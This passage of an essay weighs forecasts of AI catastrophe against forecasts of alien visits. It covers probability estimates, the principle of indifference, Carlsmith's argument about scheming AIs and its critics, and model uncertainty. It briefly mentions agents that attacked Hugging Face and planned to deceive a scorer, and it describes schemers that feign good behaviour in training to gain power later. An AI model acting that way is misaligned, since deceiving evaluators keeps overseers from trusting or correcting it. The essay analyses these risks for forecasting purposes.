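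Soares's wide uncertainty about aliens is sensible, but he didn't extend it to AI. He considered it implausible that a misaligned AI would have much in common with us. Part of this follows from his definition of "aligned", which covers any AI that reliably does what we want, even if nobody planned it. The rest depends on whether an alien's having our kind of origin matters more than an AI's learning from our culture. Nobody has examined an alien, and nobody knows how much a model's training text shapes its goals, so it's hard to see how Soares could be nearly certain about AI while being so unsure about aliens.

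### Doubts about very high estimates

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 because many of the arguments he had absorbed began with AI designs imagined before the success of deep learning. He thought these arguments were good for finding things that could go wrong but didn't show that those things would. Alien values, a desire for world domination and skilled long-term deception might be features of those designs and not of the systems companies build.

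Some of this is out of date because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did plan to deceive a scorer. But METR found no evidence that they wanted to rule the world, so Sempere's doubt still applies to that part of the argument.

He also worried about which arguments people hear, because a small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case for danger and no group had put comparable effort into the case against. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith have a reply to every common objection. People who think the subject is silly usually do something else, so the defenders seem to win every debate, whether or not they are right.

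This imbalance is a reason to distrust the feeling that one side has better answers, but it doesn't mean any of those answers is mistaken. The imbalance has shrunk now that Thorstad, Gallow, and Barnett and his colleagues have published detailed criticism. Some of these critics, such as Barnett, have a financial interest in reassuring people.

Sempere put the chance that advanced power-seeking AI would become feasible by 2070 at around 40%, and the chance of doom at around 10%. If doom by that date requires such systems, his figures imply about a one in four chance of it once they become feasible. This is the figure to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, because they predict what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. Sempere is much less confident of doom than they are, but much more concerned than LeCun, who isn't worried at all.

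### Which forecasts survive

Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that a superintelligence would probably kill us if it had no concern for us, could use what we need to live, and couldn't be stopped. The premise about its motives is explicit, and the forecast doesn't depend on guessing its methods. They can also say that losing control of a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. They can't yet say that everyone would almost certainly die, because they would need to know that training will almost never produce even a slight concern that keeps some people alive.

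On the other side, Christiano's claim that some people might well survive a takeover passes the test, as does Pinker's claim that a harmless superintelligence is possible. LeCun and Zador's "It wouldn't" fails for the same reason as "everyone dies", since they would have to know that harmful goals almost never arise. Yudkowsky can still assign a low probability to alien visitors who half-hide in giant craft, but his argument doesn't justify advising us to leave them out of our thinking.

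## Putting a probability on the forecast and acting on it

"Unlikely" can mean one chance in ten or one in a billion. Forecasters who stop claiming that something will never happen still have to say roughly how likely it is, because the probability can change which precautions are worth taking.

### Hanson's one in ten thousand

Robin Hanson's estimate for alien visitors is easy to examine because he divided his story about them into four steps. He gave each at least a 10% chance, assuming that the ones before it had happened:

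1. Life drifted to Earth from within the Sun's birth cluster.
2. A sibling star produced a much older civilisation.
3. That civilisation chose not to expand, and came here to stop us from expanding.
4. The visitors half-show themselves while they wait.

Four factors of 10% multiply to one in 10,000. Hanson treated this as a minimum because the true chance of each step could well be higher. He then compared it with the priors in criminal trials. The chance that a random person will try to kill another particular person in a particular hour is below one in a trillion, yet courts accept testimony as evidence of attempted murder. He concluded that nobody can dismiss alien visits without examining the reports in detail. The comparison of priors is fair, but it leaves out how often honest witnesses are wrong, and people probably misidentify lights in the sky much more often than they misidentify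 an attempted murder.

Readers objected mainly to step 4. One commenter argued that because we don't know the aliens' goals, we should consider any one detailed behaviour very improbable, even if we can think of a motive for it, because that motive will depend on a tiny fraction of the goals aliens might have. The commenter would give a decent chance only to behaviour that would serve a wide range of goals. If the commenter is right and step 4 deserves only one in 1,000, Hanson's total falls to one in a million.

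Vinding was more generous than Hanson. He supposed that if advanced aliens were around Earth, there would be a 10% chance that they left no trace, 30% that people would see them occasionally, and 60% that they would be plainly visible. His main reason for the first two figures was that gathering information would serve many goals, which is the kind of reason the commenter had asked for. But it better explains why aliens would watch us than why they would let us see them occasionally.

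Vinding also started from a higher prior. He gave a 10% chance that at least one civilisation could have reached us by now, and a 10% chance that such a civilisation would be here, for a combined prior of 1%. To check the second figure, he asked how likely humans would be to keep probes around other planets with life if we could. If people have seen nothing truly unusual, which he thought 98% likely if no aliens are here, his 1% falls to about 0.1%. If they have occasionally seen truly unusual craft, which he thought only 1.5% likely if no aliens are here, his figures give about 17%. He admitted that somebody could defend a prior a few orders of magnitude lower.

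Multiplying steps can also make alien visits look absurd. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania lists conditions that would all have to hold. The one he finds funniest is that the aliens are capable enough to get here but so incompetent that they keep getting caught, though never too obviously. This is roughly Hanson's step 4, that the aliens are half-visible, with incompetence added as the explanation. Aliens might also let themselves be glimpsed on purpose, so the chance that they are half-visible is larger than the chance that they are half-visible through incompetence. Anyone who multiplies steps has to add up the probabilities of all the routes to the result. Hanson's figure covers only one route, which is partly why it is a minimum.

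### What follows from ignorance

Hanson, Vinding and the commenter knew equally little about what aliens want, but Hanson gave much the same behaviour a 10% chance, Vinding a 30% chance and the commenter a tiny one. The *principle of indifference* says that if you have no reason to favour one possibility over another, you should give them equal probabilities, and this can make ignorance seem to support any of these figures.

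If you assign equal probability to each way aliens might behave, the probabilities depend on how you divide up the options, even when you have learned nothing new about aliens. Suppose the options are "half-hidden" and "anything else". Half-hidden gets 50%. If you then split "anything else" into complete concealment and open contact, half-hidden gets 33%. If you list 10,000 detailed patterns of behaviour, each gets 0.01%.

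A more careful list won't always help. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone picks a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
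- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4.

Each method assigns equal probability to its own set of possibilities, and the question doesn't specify which method to use. You can answer the question only if you know how somebody will choose the chord. Similarly, to get a good probability for what an alien or an AI wants, we need to know something about the process that produced it.

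### Counting the goals an AI might have

Some arguments about AI try to avoid needing that knowledge by counting the kinds of AI that training could produce. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives two. A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power and pursue other aims later. Carlsmith's strict argument is that an AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still have a reason to score well. There are therefore more kinds of schemer, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

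Carlsmith's weaker, hazy argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He finds this more convincing than the stronger version, though he calls it "not especially principled".

Nora Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parody about a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and the network was trained on only 992. Of all the possible sets of answers that get those 992 right, nearly all get most of the others wrong. So by Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should *overfit*, which means doing well on its training examples and badly on everything else. But it learned to add pairs it had not been trained on.

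Other researchers had trained networks to overfit that badly by rewarding them for failing on new examples. These networks got near-perfect scores on the training data but did no better than chance on other data. Ordinary training rarely finds such networks.

The parody is a good answer to the strict argument because it shows that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the examples. It is weaker evidence that schemers are unlikely. A network that can't add will get new sums wrong, but a schemer would also do well on new questions, so success on them doesn't distinguish it from an honest system. One reader also objected that engineers had to work hard to learn how to prevent overfitting, and that nobody has had comparable practice at preventing scheming.

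Belrose and Pope also think it is a mistake to count goals, because a goal is only a way of describing a pattern of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that another program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that if it considered vastly more plans, it would find ones that fooled the rating program, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital. This shows that a system can have an explicit target without pursuing it by every available means. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did look for unexpected means of passing their test, so the hospital system may not be typical.

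If you refute an argument for a risk, you return to the probability you would have given without that argument, which may not be low. So Belrose and Pope go too far when they conclude that rejecting the principle of indifference leaves very little reason to worry about schemers. They do offer some separate reasons for a low probability. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. A claim like this about training can support a low probability if it is true of the systems people will build.

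*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a middle position. In the comments, the author considers all possible DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Only a tiny fraction of those organisms would have legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs because legs are useful. Nobody knows whether leaving people alive is similarly easy to select for in AI. The author accepts that counting gives us some evidence, but thinks that evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

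### Cowen and the starship

In his 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen recommended going ahead with AI even though its long-term effects are unknown. He argued that nobody is good at predicting the longer-term results of radical technologies, and that nobody at the beginning of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. People could have refused to use fire because it burns things down, and he thinks it is good that they didn't.

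Cowen also warned that long arguments about AI make people too pessimistic. Destroying is easier than creating, so a catastrophe is easier to describe in advance than how a transformed society would hold together. He called extinction a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". In the podcast he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people who worry about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

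The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but we wouldn't conclude that we were safe.

Alexander considered whether Cowen had a better argument in mind, one that relied on a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, so the rate for inventions is about 0%. But Alexander could also count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species arose from an earlier relative of ours. By his account, the newcomers wiped out the older species every time, so that rate is about 100%. Choosing between these rates requires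 arguing about which cases AI resembles, which is as hard as the original question.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander's starship might carry scientists, missionaries or traders who want uranium, or everyone aboard might have died long ago. Using such a list to reassure people relies on the principle of indifference again, because it treats every outcome as equally likely. If the aliens kill us in only one of 100 listed outcomes, the chance of death comes out at 1%, and you could halve it by thinking of another hundred harmless outcomes, however far-fetched.

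Alexander estimated a 33% chance of extinction from AI and challenged Cowen to give a number. He also claimed that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% probability. This rule works only while you don't know the alternatives. Once you know that a bloxor has exactly one colour, you can't give 50% each to red, blue and green.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't make anyone safe. A more charitable reading is that Cowen was recommending a policy of letting people try new things without knowing the results, because this has usually turned out well. The record supports that policy for technologies whose worst results a society can survive. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because of a selection effect. Nobody would be here to count an invention that had killed everybody, so we would see no extinctions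 in the record even if some past inventions had been very dangerous.

### Uncertainty that resists numbers

The economist Frank Knight distinguished chances we can only estimate from those we can calculate, as with dice, or measure from past cases. People now use *Knightian uncertainty* to mean uncertainty that can't be quantified, and some conclude that nobody should give a probability of AI catastrophe.

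The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that this disagreement often prevents people from discussing AI itself. He gives the example of somebody who has thought about AI a lot and sees almost no plausible ways for humanity to survive. One listener might translate that into a 90% chance of catastrophe. Another might translate it into 10%, because she thinks that the hardest part of predicting the future is knowing which questions to ask, and that the important ones may not have occurred to anybody yet.

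These two listeners could agree on every argument about AI and differ only in how much they trust such arguments. Ngo therefore advises people to say how many ways out they see and why, so that others can point out any they missed. If they start with "90%", the conversation is likely to turn to whether anyone could know that.

But people who refuse to give a number still have to act, and their actions suggest one. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* imagined an observer in a separate reality who would receive a billion dollars if superintelligence didn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it did. Refusing this bet would be absurd, but accepting it makes sense only if you think the chance of survival is more than about one in 100 billion. The post's author replied that they would accept bets at extreme odds but not at odds close to even. That is a reasonable way to express deep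 uncertainty when a single figure would be too precise, because it gives a range that still excludes "practically zero" and "practically certain".

Readers of Ngo's post argued about how doubt affects a pessimistic forecast. One pointed out that if you admit your theory may be wrong, you fall back on what you would believe without it, which may not be reassuring either.

### Allowing for a mistaken theory

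Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A mean that the argument behind an estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw. The chance that the theory or argument behind an estimate is wrong is called *model uncertainty*.

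One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess at the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Physicists also missed a flaw in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which relied partly on the fact that natural collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that any observers would find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. They corrected the argument and found that the risk was still tiny.

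Allowing for error in the argument matters more when the estimate is smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough for anyone to be that sure. The same small allowance for error might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, a negligible difference.

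Dismissive forecasts about AI usually come with a theory of motives. Let X now be that a superintelligence, if people build one, kills everyone. If there may be many separately trained systems, X has to include harm from any of them. Suppose that a forecaster's theory implies a 0.1% risk, that she is 90% confident in the theory, and that she would put the risk at 10% if it were wrong:

P(X) = 0.1% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 0.09% + 1% = 1.09%

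These inputs are only illustrations, but with them, more than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the second term. If she refined her theory until it implied no risk, the total would fall only to 1%. If she instead put the risk at 30% when the theory was wrong, the total would rise to 3.09%. She should therefore spend her time estimating how likely the theory is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

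Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations are correct. A forecaster who was 97% sure of the theory, 94% sure of the model if the theory was correct, and 99% sure of the calculations would be about 90% sure that all three were correct. LeCun and Zador's forecast was weakest in its model, which applied a well-supported theory about evolution to AI.

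Now take somebody whose theory implies a 99% chance that everyone dies. He is also 90% confident in it, and would put the risk at 30% if it were wrong:

P(X) = 99% × 90% + 30% × 10% = 89.1% + 3% = 92.1%

Here the first term makes up nearly all of the total, so the total depends mostly on his confidence in the theory. If he lowered that confidence to 50%, the total would fall to 64.5%. If he kept it at 90% and instead lowered his estimate for the case where the theory is wrong from 30% to 10%, the total would still be about 90%. His doubts change the chance that somebody lives proportionally more, raising it from 1% to 7.9%, and seven of those 7.9 points come from the possibility that he is wrong.

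Most people have heard both theories and should give some weight to each. Suppose you give 45% to the reassuring theory, 10% to the theory of doom, and 45% to neither being right, in which case you put the risk at 10%. The total risk is about 14%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the theory of doom. To change the result much, you would need evidence about that theory, such as what training does to a system's motives.

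The hardest input to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it is for the collider, and for AI it means guessing what would happen for reasons nobody has understood. A forecaster can make this estimate matter less by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument had a 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time, and the total in the dismissive example would drop from 1.09% to about 0.2%. This calculation only works if the arguments are independent. "It will have no harmful goals" and "engineers will contain it" might both fail if AI systems turned out much more capable than expected.

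Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that we should take safety reports at face value, the report's estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

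### When the number changes the decision

Vinding argues that even a one in 10,000 chance of aliens near Earth would make them worth thinking about, because their presence would have such large implications. He cites research showing that people tend to consider only the most likely explanation and treat the others as impossible. A safety engineer who reasoned this way would never prepare for a failure, because on most days the most likely outcome is that nothing breaks.

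He doesn't claim that such a small probability should dominate our decisions, and it is hard to say what it should change. He suggests that near aliens might expect more conflict with other civilisations if we prepared to fight them, and more cooperation if we seemed willing to cooperate. But he isn't sure which would be better, because preparing for conflict might help them defeat a much worse third civilisation. Until somebody knows, raising the probability from 0.1% to 10% would give us no reason to favour either approach. It would be a better reason to fund research, such as work on better sensors.

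With AI, the possible precautions are clearer. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, r the fraction of that risk that a precaution would remove, N the number of people alive, and C the number of lives that the precaution would cost. Counting only the lives of people alive now, the precaution is worthwhile if:

p × r × N > C

Suppose that some extra testing would remove 1% of the risk but delay useful medicines, leading to 10,000 deaths. With eight billion people at risk, the testing is worthwhile if p is above about one in 8,000. The forecaster with the reassuring theory should therefore support it even before she allows for mistakes, because her estimate of 0.1% is above that threshold.

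A long delay is harder to justify. If it would remove 5% of the risk but lead to ten million deaths, p has to be above 2.5%. Correcting p changes the decision only if it crosses that threshold, so moving from 1.09% to 14% matters, but moving from 0.1% to 1.09% or from 99% to 92% doesn't. Two people who disagree about whether the risk is 40% or 90% could agree about this delay and only need to argue about one that would lead to more deaths.

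In practice, every number in such a calculation is rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA about a possible disaster without large statistical trials. It argues that we must use rough probabilities whenever we can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice.

*Pascal's mugging* is the worry that somebody could make us do almost anything by claiming that a huge enough disaster might follow if we don't. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but somebody can claim a large probability as easily as a large disaster. Thorstad objects to writers who give an unlikely claim "just 1%" and then rely on enormous stakes to make their case, because they still need evidence for the 1%. The same objection applies to anyone who picks the fallback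 risk in the formula for model uncertainty to get the answer they want. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, but for AI there are at least some reasons to take a fallback risk of several percent seriously, such as the usefulness of resources for many goals and the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Cowen could accept a 10% risk and still oppose the long delay. If he thought the delay would remove only one hundredth of that risk, it would save an expected eight million lives, fewer than the ten million lost to the delay. He might also think that governments strong enough to enforce the delay would themselves be dangerous. He and Alexander would then disagree about what the delay would achieve, and agreeing on a probability of doom would not settle that.
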